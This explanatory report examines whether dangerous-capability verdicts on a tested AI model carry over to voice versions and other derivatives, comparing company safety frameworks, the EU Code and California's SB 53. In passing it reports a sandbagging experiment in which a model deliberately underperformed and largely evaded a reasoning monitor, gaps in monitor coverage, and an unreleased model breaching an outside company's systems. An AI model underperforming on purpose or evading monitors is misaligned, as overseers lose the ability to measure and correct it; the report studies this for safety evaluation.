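# Whether catastrophic-risk verdicts carry over from a tested AI model to new modalities and features

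## What a catastrophic-risk verdict says and what carrying it over assumes

A catastrophic-risk verdict is an AI developer's published conclusion about whether one of its models is capable enough to help cause mass harm and, if so, whether the protections around the model suffice for release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to reach its verdicts, defines such harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies from twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add stronger protections.

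Developers report their verdicts in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. They then keep changing the model by adding speech, letting it take in images, connecting it to tools or training it further for one profession. The tested model is the parent, and whatever the developer makes from it is a derivative. Text, speech, images and video are modalities, or forms of input or output. Carrying a verdict over means applying the parent's verdict to a derivative without repeating the tests behind it. How safe that is depends a good deal on what the tests were.

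### How testers arrive at a verdict

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something an attacker would need to do to cause a catastrophe. Some look like ordinary exams. For example, OpenAI and the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, much of it known only to people who have tried the procedure. The danger threshold is 80%, the consensus score of human experts.

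Cybersecurity tests can come much closer to real attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts gave Astra, then the company's strongest released model, the source code of a hardened web browser and told it to break in. The experts supervised but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. Twelve hours later, it had adapted the attack to the official release.

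Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. An attacker will try many prompts, add tools and look for ways around refusals, so testing with little effort understates the danger. OpenAI therefore aims to test at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software, on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. On the 60 biology questions, Astra scored 63.33%, well under the mark, but it had declined to answer many of them fully. When OpenAI counted every such response as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. That second figure is an upper bound, since nobody knows how many of the withheld answers were right. Even after careful elicitation, OpenAI treats a result as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world, because better tools and prompts keep appearing. METR found provisions on elicitation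 in only seven of the twelve policies.

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Both need sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path if nobody took precautions. Despite the shared word, a Critical Capability Level in biology is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical, because both concern help to people with modest means.

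| Area | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without a person | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale (nuclear and radiological threats included) |
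| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a bare goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Equals a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or (a higher level) can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities |

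Google DeepMind also has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, an area OpenAI removed from its framework in 2025. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and cover significant rather than severe harm.

### Two claims in one verdict

OpenAI's staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report and the case for the safeguards into a Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, and the company's leadership decides. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, and acting against abusive accounts. So a verdict can combine a claim about what the model can do with a claim about whether anyone could get it to do that in practice.

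A model's capability finding can get worse while its developer still judges the risk low enough for release, as happened with Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It released the model two days later, relying entirely on those safeguards.

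A single model can also have several verdicts at once. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, at High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

### The four assumptions

Adding speech is a good test case because a developer can do it in two different ways. In a speech-to-text chain, one program turns the user's speech into text, the text model answers, and another program reads the answer aloud. The text model can be the unchanged parent. A native audio model takes in and produces sound directly. GPT-4o, the subject of OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), was an early example, with a single neural network for text, images and audio. Such a model has been trained on sound, so a developer who makes one from a text-only parent has changed the model that the testers examined.

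Now imagine a company with a text model called Marlow. Its testers put Marlow below High in cybersecurity. In biology they put it at High, and the company judged its safeguards sufficient. The company then trains Marlow further on recorded speech and releases Marlow Voice, a native audio model, with both verdicts carried over. That is reasonable if four things are true:

1. The verdict on Marlow was sound.
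2. Marlow Voice is no more capable than Marlow at the dangerous tasks.
3. Speech opens no route to harm that Marlow's tests missed.
4. The safeguards that the biology verdict relies on also work in speech.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

Suppose Marlow's cybersecurity capability is above the High threshold, but the testers used the ordinary release version, which refused a third of the tasks, and scored each refusal as a failure. A verdict that Marlow is below High would then be wrong, and it would be just as wrong for Marlow Voice, which is equally capable. A model can also score too low because it underperforms on purpose, which is called sandbagging and is harder to notice. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a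 monitor that examined its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but not whether it would do so unasked. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

Or suppose the testers were right about Marlow, but the engineers built Marlow Voice from a newer version with extra training in programming, and it can now finish the intrusion tasks that Marlow failed. Rerunning the old tests would reveal this, provided scores on those tests can still rise. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, so a more capable derivative of Astra could not score higher.

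Developers sometimes reach a verdict by comparing the model with another one instead. OpenAI skipped the Critical-level biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, because Luna had scored below an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every High-level test, and GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical thresholds. This is sensible if models rank in the same order on both sets of tests, but the order holds only roughly. GPT-6 Sol, which is cheaper and generally weaker than Astra, narrowly beat it on two of the four Critical-level biology tests.

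Repeating old tests won't reveal a hazard they never covered. Marlow Voice might have the same knowledge of computer intrusion as Marlow and still be able to phone a company's help desk, sound like a flustered employee and obtain a new password. Marlow's tests used a command line and included no phone calls. OpenAI found a somewhat similar surprise in a real model while testing GPT-4o. In rare cases, the model unintentionally began imitating the user's voice. The company restricted the model to preset voices and added a detector for departures from them. Impersonation alone falls far short of mass harm, but it could be one step in a larger attack.

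The last example is Marlow's biology safeguards. The company tuned its filter on typed messages, but the filter now runs on transcripts full of hesitations and misheard names of organisms. It misses requests that it would have blocked in writing, so that protection is lost even though the model has gained no new knowledge and the route to harm is not new. Existing safeguards give reason to worry about this. OpenAI uses classifiers that look for warning patterns in a model's internal activity, and it has to train and tune them separately for each model because the patterns differ. Coverage can also change when the model stays the same. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorized behaviour does not run on Astra in one of the company's programming interfaces, and in another it cannot pause certain conversations automatically.

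Speed is another difficulty with voice. OpenAI's activity classifiers pause the output while a second check for harm runs. GPT-4o responded to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, so users would probably notice the pause. That would give a product team a reason to shorten the check.

All four assumptions have to hold, so confidence that they all do is usually lower than confidence in each one. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each can be only 80% to 95% sure that all four hold, depending on how much the possible failures overlap. If they are independent, the figure is about 81%.

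### How the parent's level changes the question

Marlow's cybersecurity verdict does not depend on the fourth assumption. Marlow was below High, so the company never claimed that safeguards were holding back a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind likewise accepts the risk of a model below its capability levels because such a model should lack the abilities that severe harm requires. The verdict therefore carries over only if the derivative also stays below the threshold. A rough comparison with the parent can be enough if the parent scored a tenth of the threshold, but if it scored just below, a modest gain from extra training or better tools could overturn the verdict.

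The position is reversed for Marlow's biology verdict, because everyone already accepts that the model can do dangerous things. Showing that Marlow Voice is slightly weaker than Marlow matters little unless the difference puts it below High. The reviewer's time is better spent checking whether the refusals, filters and monitoring still work when people speak to the model. Capability still matters in one respect, because a model derived from one rated High can reach Critical.

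With Astra in cybersecurity even that last concern goes away, since OpenAI has no threshold above Critical. The argument for any Astra derivative rests on safeguards. Yet the same derivative would raise the opposite question in AI self-improvement, where Astra is below High. A one-line statement that a new product "inherits Astra's verdict" would therefore bundle together at least two arguments that need different evidence. (OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would revise its framework, so the levels themselves may change.)

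### The case for reuse

Full testing is slow and expensive. OpenAI estimates that one measured part of the automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one GPU running for nearly 23 years. That excludes the computing power for the attacking models. Four private firms also attacked the safeguards. Outside testers are scarce and short of time. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not complete its planned tests of how well monitors can oversee Astra when it works as an agent. Testing a new voice for an old model takes testers' time away from the next frontier model, which is more likely to be dangerous.

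Releases have also become more frequent. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and that testing has to keep up. Most product changes, such as a warmer speaking style or faster replies, have no plausible connection with pathogens or software exploits. OpenAI also expected that most releases might need few new safeguards, because many existing ones carry over between products. Requiring every test after every change would be so burdensome that developers would have good reason to run the tests badly.

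These are good arguments against repeating every test, but they are much weaker against a quick check of the assumption in doubt. OpenAI ran its catastrophic-risk tests on GPT-4o in text and repeated only the persuasion test in voice. But it also converted existing sets of written questions to speech with a voice generator and scored transcripts of the model's answers, so it could reuse the questions and the software around them. The method has gaps, because equations and computer code convert badly to speech and a synthetic voice in a quiet recording is easier to understand than a person in a noisy room. It still takes far less effort than a 29-hour attack on a browser.

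## What company frameworks and laws require when a tested model is changed

Every rule on re-testing has a trigger, a kind of change that requires the developer to reassess the model. Very few of the triggers now in force are numerical. Most depend on words such as "significant" or "material", and the developer usually decides whether a change qualifies.

The rules also differ in legal force. A company's framework is a promise that the company can rewrite. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) makes part of that promise legally binding by requiring the largest developers, since January 2026, to publish a framework and comply with it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

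### OpenAI's framework before and after April 2025

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to run its dangerous-capability tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. One trigger was a more than twofold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, applies to new or updated deployments that have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. For these deployments, OpenAI runs all its automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group can also ask for slower work by experts.

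| Matter | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | Tests before, during and after training | Tests before every external release |
| Copies that testers fine-tune for misuse | Tests on such copies as a general rule | Mentioned only as an example, for models whose weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) OpenAI will release |
| Fine-tuned or smaller products made from a tested parent | No separate rule, but any non-trivial capability change calls for tests | Ordinarily no additional safety measures if the parent was below High, unless there is reason to believe capability has risen significantly |
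| New features and deployment conditions | No separate rule | Covered if a significant change makes an existing report no longer reasonably applicable; examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant features |
| Agents | No separate rule | Covered if they substantially advance the capability frontier, even when only OpenAI's staff use them |
| The model with its safeguards on | The same capability tests again | A separate assessment of each safeguard |

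Version 2 is stricter in one respect for a team adding voice. The 2023 triggers all concern the model. If the makers of Marlow, the imaginary text model from the previous section, had put it unchanged into a speech-to-text chain, the 2023 text would not clearly have required new capability tests. Under version 2, the ability to hold a phone call could count as a significant new feature, even though the model is the same.

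Version 2 is looser in another respect. In 2023, OpenAI committed to testing whether capability had changed. Version 2 covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Detecting an unexpected increase requires some measurement, but version 2 sets no minimum check for releases that the company assumes are minor.

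OpenAI's exemption for fine-tuned products appears in a footnote and applies only if the parent model had not crossed a High threshold. It therefore does not cover an Astra derivative in biology or cybersecurity, where Astra is at High and Critical respectively. The wording leaves unclear whether the exemption applies in a third area, where Astra is below High. The footnote also concerns additional safety measures, which may not mean tests.

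OpenAI has already made its case for Astra's safeguards at the top cybersecurity threshold. Under the general rule, a voice version of Astra is therefore outside the framework's scope in that area unless adding speech means the case no longer reasonably applies. So someone has to consider whether the safeguards work in speech to determine whether the framework requires that question to be considered.

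When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a release, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI promises to publish its results for major deployments, but not decisions that a release was not covered. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the group excluded a voice feature or never discussed it.

### Adler's objection about fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected publicly in April 2025 that version 2 of the company's safety framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. The headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), which covered the new version, was about the removal of persuasion from the tracked risks.

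The two documents largely support Adler. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" without safeguards, and it did not make this conditional on releasing the weights. In version 2, OpenAI tailors the tests to the access that attackers are likely to have, and says it might fine-tune the model if the weights will be public. OpenAI does not mention dropping the general commitment to test fine-tuned versions in any of the change log's twelve entries. The closest entry describes a range of techniques for approximating what a determined attacker could extract.

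Days before version 2 came out, OpenAI responded to a related criticism by telling the *Financial Times* that there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning and that it was confident its methods were the best it could do. Version 2 suggests a stronger defence, which is that a copy retrained for misuse may overstate what someone could get from the model if they can only send it prompts and cannot retrain it.

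That is a reasonable way to judge Marlow as the company sells it, but it makes the verdict less useful for derivatives. Suppose testers had trained a copy of Marlow hard on virology and it had still stayed below High. The result would cover much of what a later version for pharmaceutical companies might be able to do. Without that test, they know only how Marlow behaves with its original training, and they have to ask again whether each fine-tuned product stays below High. The 2023 rule was written to find the worst case for one model, but following it would also have made that model's verdict easier to reuse.

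### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI's rules may change soon. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework but gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described a rewrite already in progress. The rewrite followed early evidence of Astra's cybersecurity abilities and a breach in which another unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

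In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It placed Astra at Critical on 1 September using the existing definition, and it appears not to have published a new version by early December 2026.

The August announcement has no rule on when adding voice or a tool requires new tests. It is mostly about the dangers of training and testing powerful models inside the company. It does affect some derivatives, because OpenAI now requires monitoring of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and during evaluations that involve tools. Retraining Astra as a voice agent that uses tools would probably qualify. But this monitoring is meant to detect unauthorised behaviour during training and testing, and it does not measure how much the finished product could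 help an attacker.

Later OpenAI posts also emphasize training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out protections for research, internal use and external release. Until a new framework appears, a reviewer has to use the April 2025 triggers.

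### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires the company to assess a frontier model before its first external release. Under wording introduced in September 2025, the company must also assess later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. This duty lasts until the company retires the model or releases a more capable one.

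Live voice is new, but the wording leaves open whether it is a meaningful new capability. One reviewer might say it is, because the model can now hold a phone conversation with a stranger. Another might count only abilities that bring the model closer to a Critical Capability Level, and conclude that live voice is not one because it adds no knowledge of pathogens or software flaws.

Anthropic's rule used to be more quantitative. Version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic based the second trigger on time because it had no good way to measure such improvements.

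A time limit for re-testing is useful for derivative models because it applies even if no one notices that small changes have added up. A developer might release six updates in a row, each a little more capable than the one before and none significant by itself. If it compares each update only with its predecessor, it may never re-test, although the sixth is very different from the model that the testers examined.

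Version 3, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, centers on Risk Reports about the company's models, published every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. A voice version no more capable than its parent would normally be covered only in the next report. Regular reports also limit drift, but a new product could be in use for months before a report covers it.

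### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

Of these rules, the EU Code most directly addresses comparisons between models. Its safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Signatories assess each such model before placing it on the market and send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. They must run evaluations in the modalities relevant to the risk, so it is hard to argue that text scores are always enough.

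The Code lightens some duties if the developer can compare the model with a "safe reference model". An older model qualifies as a reference for a particular risk if all of these are true:

- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and its Model Report delivered to the AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and affordances (what its tools and settings let it do). The Code presumes this for a developer's own models.
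- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer, again for that particular risk, if it meets three more conditions:

- **Risk scenarios.** The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- **Light benchmarks.** On relevant, state-of-the-art benchmarks that are quick to run, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
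- **Known differences.** The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

If the developer lacks information about the reference model, it has to allow a sufficient safety margin.

These conditions are close to the four assumptions behind any carried-over verdict. The requirements for the reference model concern whether the parent's verdict was sound, the benchmarks concern whether the derivative is more capable, and the scenarios concern new routes to harm. The conditions also include safeguards among the known differences between the two models.

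Marlow Voice shows why the Code requires more than benchmarks. Even if it scored two points below Marlow on every quick test, it could fail the scenario condition in cybersecurity because of the help-desk call, and the known-differences condition in biology because the filter has trouble with transcripts.

The rule also has weak points. A developer that has never tested its filter on speech can truthfully say it knows of no difference. The requirement that risks be reasonably foreseeable limits this excuse, but people can disagree about what was foreseeable before a product existed. Developers also choose which benchmarks are relevant. Two models with perfect scores would pass the comparison, though a benchmark that easy may no longer count as state of the art. A model released before July 2025 can also serve as a reference without having had the full assessment.

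The rule mainly relieves the developer of outside scrutiny. The developer need not have independent evaluators test the model for that risk before release, nor give them free access to do so afterwards. It can also skip the Model Report updates that the Code otherwise requires every six months for the most capable models, provided the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk identified. The developer must still assess the model itself, so the rule does not excuse it from all testing.

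The relief can also end. If the reference model loses its status, for example because someone finds a serious flaw, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work it skipped. This is a sensible response to the risk that one mistaken verdict affects a whole family of products, although those products may stay on sale during the six months.

### How OpenAI applies the EU rule

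In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its wider approach. The new framework uses a much lower bar for harm, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. A voice feature that raises the chance of an attack killing a hundred people could therefore matter under the new framework but fall below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

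For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI says it will update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Its examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, and a use of the model or an integration into OpenAI's systems that materially increases risk. Marlow Voice could fit the first example and an unchanged Marlow in a speech-to-text chain could fit the second, so the rule doesn't depend on how the engineers add the voice. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, the Code requires it to finish the assessment and the update before putting the change on the market.

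OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under the Code. The framework specifies no reference models, benchmarks or margins for judging whether a model is similarly safe or safer. Even when OpenAI is exempt from the regular update, it must still act if a change undermines the earlier reasoning.

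Two other practices could help with derivatives. OpenAI says it "may" run "lighter-touch" evaluations at points such as the release of an updated model, to find out whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework lacks this kind of quick check, but OpenAI has not committed to running one each time. The company also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. If the record for a text model said "valid only while users type their requests", a reviewer would know that adding speech input meant reconsidering whether the risks were acceptable.

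It is also unclear whether Marlow Voice counts as a new model or an update to Marlow. OpenAI runs its automated tests on every model in scope before deployment. That rule applies in full if Marlow Voice is a new model, but the looser rules on updates apply if it is an update. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat further training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle, which favours treating Marlow Voice as an update.

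### California's "substantially modified" models

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must list the model's forms of output, so newly added voice output would at least appear there. Large developers must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments required by their own frameworks, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

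The Act requires disclosure but doesn't prescribe a test for modified models, so a company whose framework requires no test could comply with a summary that contains very little detail. But the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

The Act does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it decides when the term applies. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the Act, but the document contains no explicit test for substantial modification. The closest passages cover Model Report updates, which are limited to models subject to the EU AI Act, and optional lighter-touch evaluations. The Preparedness Framework has a fuller list of triggers, but OpenAI has not designated it as its framework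 under the Act, so California may not be able to enforce it.

### Adding live voice under each rule

The table applies the rules to Marlow, assuming that it is large enough to fall under both laws and that its maker had adopted each framework. The second column covers Marlow used unchanged in a speech-to-text chain, and the third covers Marlow Voice.

| Rule | Unchanged Marlow in a chain | Marlow Voice | Left to the developer's judgement |
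|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 (replaced) | No clear trigger for capability tests | Tests as needed to catch a non-trivial capability change | What counts as non-trivial |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tests if voice makes an existing report no longer reasonably applicable | The same, or if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly | Whether the feature is significant and the old reports still apply |
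| Google DeepMind | New assessment only if voice makes this a later version with meaningful new capabilities | New assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | Whether voice is a "meaningful" capability |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Next regular Risk Report | The same, with an earlier discussion if it is significantly more capable | What counts as significantly more capable |
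| EU Code | New assessment before release if voice materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | The same; outside testing can be skipped if it is similarly safe or safer | Which scenarios are foreseeable, which benchmarks are relevant and which differences matter |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Report update if the integration materially increases risk; optional light tests | Report update if further training materially changes capabilities; optional light tests | What is material, and whether to run the light tests |
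| SB 53 | Probably no new report, since the model is unmodified | Transparency report if substantially modified; no prescribed tests | What "substantially modified" means, which the developer's framework must explain |

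## Arguing that a new voice model is weaker than a model already tested

Most of these rules depend on whether the changed model is significantly more capable than one the developer has already assessed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have skipped dangerous-capability tests for some voice models, arguing that the new model is less capable. This is a bounding argument, which holds that if a stronger model stayed below a threshold, a weaker relative must be below it too.

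Suppose the High threshold on Marlow's intrusion test is 60 points, Marlow scored 48, and Marlow Voice is five points weaker. Marlow Voice would then score about 43, and the company would learn little by running the test again. Write *c* for the most a model can do at the dangerous task when someone gets the best out of it, and *T* for the threshold. The argument is then:

*c*(Marlow Voice) ≤ *c*(Marlow) < *T*

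Nobody can observe *c* directly, though. The company has Marlow's test score, which may be lower than the best Marlow can do, and it may have compared the two models only on a different task, such as answering science questions. So the argument is sound only if the testers got close to Marlow's best performance and the comparison ranks the models in the same order as the dangerous task would. The argument also doesn't cover any route to harm that Marlow's tests missed, such as the help-desk call.

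The argument is no use in biology, where Marlow is already High.

### GPT-4o: one network, tested in text

For GPT-4o in August 2024, the "stronger model" was GPT-4o itself in text mode, because OpenAI ran its cybersecurity, biology and autonomy tests only in text.

The cybersecurity test consisted of 172 puzzles from hacking competitions. GPT-4o had a command line, standard attack tools and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. With ten attempts at each puzzle, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In biology, experts and novices answered questions about making a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. In the autonomy tests, GPT-4o failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources, although it completed some of the steps.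 OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low in all three areas, the level below Medium and two below High.

Reusing those ratings for voice assumes that a person who speaks to GPT-4o cannot get more out of it than a person who types. OpenAI had a little evidence for this, since it rated voice below text in persuasion. It also tested spoken general knowledge, including virology and computer security, but to compare results across speakers' voices. For medical knowledge, it ran 22 evaluations in text and acknowledged the need to test whether the results transferred to audio.

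The missing tests probably did not matter for cybersecurity and autonomy. GPT-4o solved 1% of professional cybersecurity puzzles, and nobody has suggested how adding speech could make it a serious attacker. The safety margin is harder to judge in biology, where GPT-4o scored 69% on questions about hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting.

### Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and its tested sibling

Google built Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a model for live spoken conversation, from Gemini 3 Pro. To assess its catastrophic risk, Google relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, another model built from Gemini 3 Pro, in Deep Think, a mode that spends extra computing power on reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) argues that Flash Live was unlikely to reach any Critical Capability Level because it was less capable than 3.1 Pro, the company's most generally capable model, which had reached none.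 Google DeepMind published no scores comparing the two models.

Comparing Flash Live with its sibling 3.1 Pro leaves some room for whatever the speech training added, because 3.1 Pro is stronger than their common ancestor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 3 Pro in cybersecurity and scored 1.27 against 1.04 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. But Flash Live may have picked up skills that 3.1 Pro never had, and a test of 3.1 Pro could not reveal them.

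The margin was also thinner in cybersecurity than in the other areas. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level as a "safety buffer". If a model is below the threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the level. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert thresholds for manipulation, AI research, misalignment, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In cybersecurity it had reached the threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it. Google DeepMind tested it further and concluded that it was still below the level. So when Flash Live came out, there was no buffer left in cybersecurity, and the verdict depended on Flash Live really being weaker. This information is not in the Flash Live card.

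Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), from August, covers models for translating and transcribing speech, and relies on tests of both 3.1 Pro and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. The company now argued that the audio models had no meaningful new capabilities relevant to its thresholds and no material increase in performance "with respect to Frontier Safety", instead of arguing that they were less capable. This argument is more relevant than the March version because it concerns dangerous abilities rather than general ones. It is also looser, since an audio model could be slightly better than the tested models and still pass.

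Meanwhile, the tested models had moved closer to the thresholds. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that the model reached the alert thresholds for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of the experts who tested it got accurate, usable information across every stage of both weapons scenarios, although the average results were modest and the model needed expert steering for certain details. It is still easy to argue that a transcription tool is weaker than a tested model if users can't get it to do anything but transcribe. That is worth checking, because Google built these tools from Gemini 3 Pro, and giving a model a narrow job does not remove its knowledge.

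Unlike "less capable", the looser wording also lets small gains add up over a series of comparisons. Google has already begun such a series with text models. In *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind reused the verdict on 3.7 Flash because it had found no material gain in the dangerous areas, though it advertised 3.8 Flash as an advance in software engineering. If Google compared a voice model only with 3.8 Flash, the voice model would be two comparisons away from the model that had the full tests.

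### GPT-Live-1 and the missing scores

OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini in July 2026. Both are native audio models that can listen and speak at the same time. They can also delegate harder work to a stronger model in the background.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed both models and decided that neither, "when operating without delegation", could plausibly be High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests because both models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking "across several intelligence evaluations". It didn't name the evaluations or give the scores.

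This reasoning holds only if GPT-5.5 Thinking was below High in self-improvement, which OpenAI didn't state in the card. It very likely was, because the stronger Astra was still below High in that category in September. The conclusion is therefore probably right, but readers have to supply that premise themselves and take it on trust that the voice model is weaker.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI instead argued that the voice models cannot run code and have no broad access to tools except through the models they delegate to. This limits what a user can do with the product, regardless of how much the model knows about hacking. The argument no longer holds once someone connects a tool, and OpenAI promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before enabling more tools.

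### How far speech lags behind text

The most direct way to measure the gap would be to give one model the same questions in text and in speech. The cards for GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live contain no such comparison, so the size of the gap must be estimated from less direct evidence.

*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026), an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports OpenAI's scores for GPT-Live-1 and its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% and Advanced Voice Mode scored 45.3%. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, the scores were 75.2% and 0.7%. GPT-Live-1 got these results at its high reasoning setting, at which it delegates to GPT-5.5 Thinking. The results show how much a voice product gains from a strong model in the background, but they don't measure how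 good GPT-Live-1 is without one, which was the subject of the Safety Advisory Group's finding.

BrowseComp allows a rough comparison between speech and text. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 84.4% for GPT-5.5, about nine points higher than GPT-Live-1 scored when backed by GPT-5.5. The settings may have differed, so the true drop from going through a voice model could be larger or smaller.

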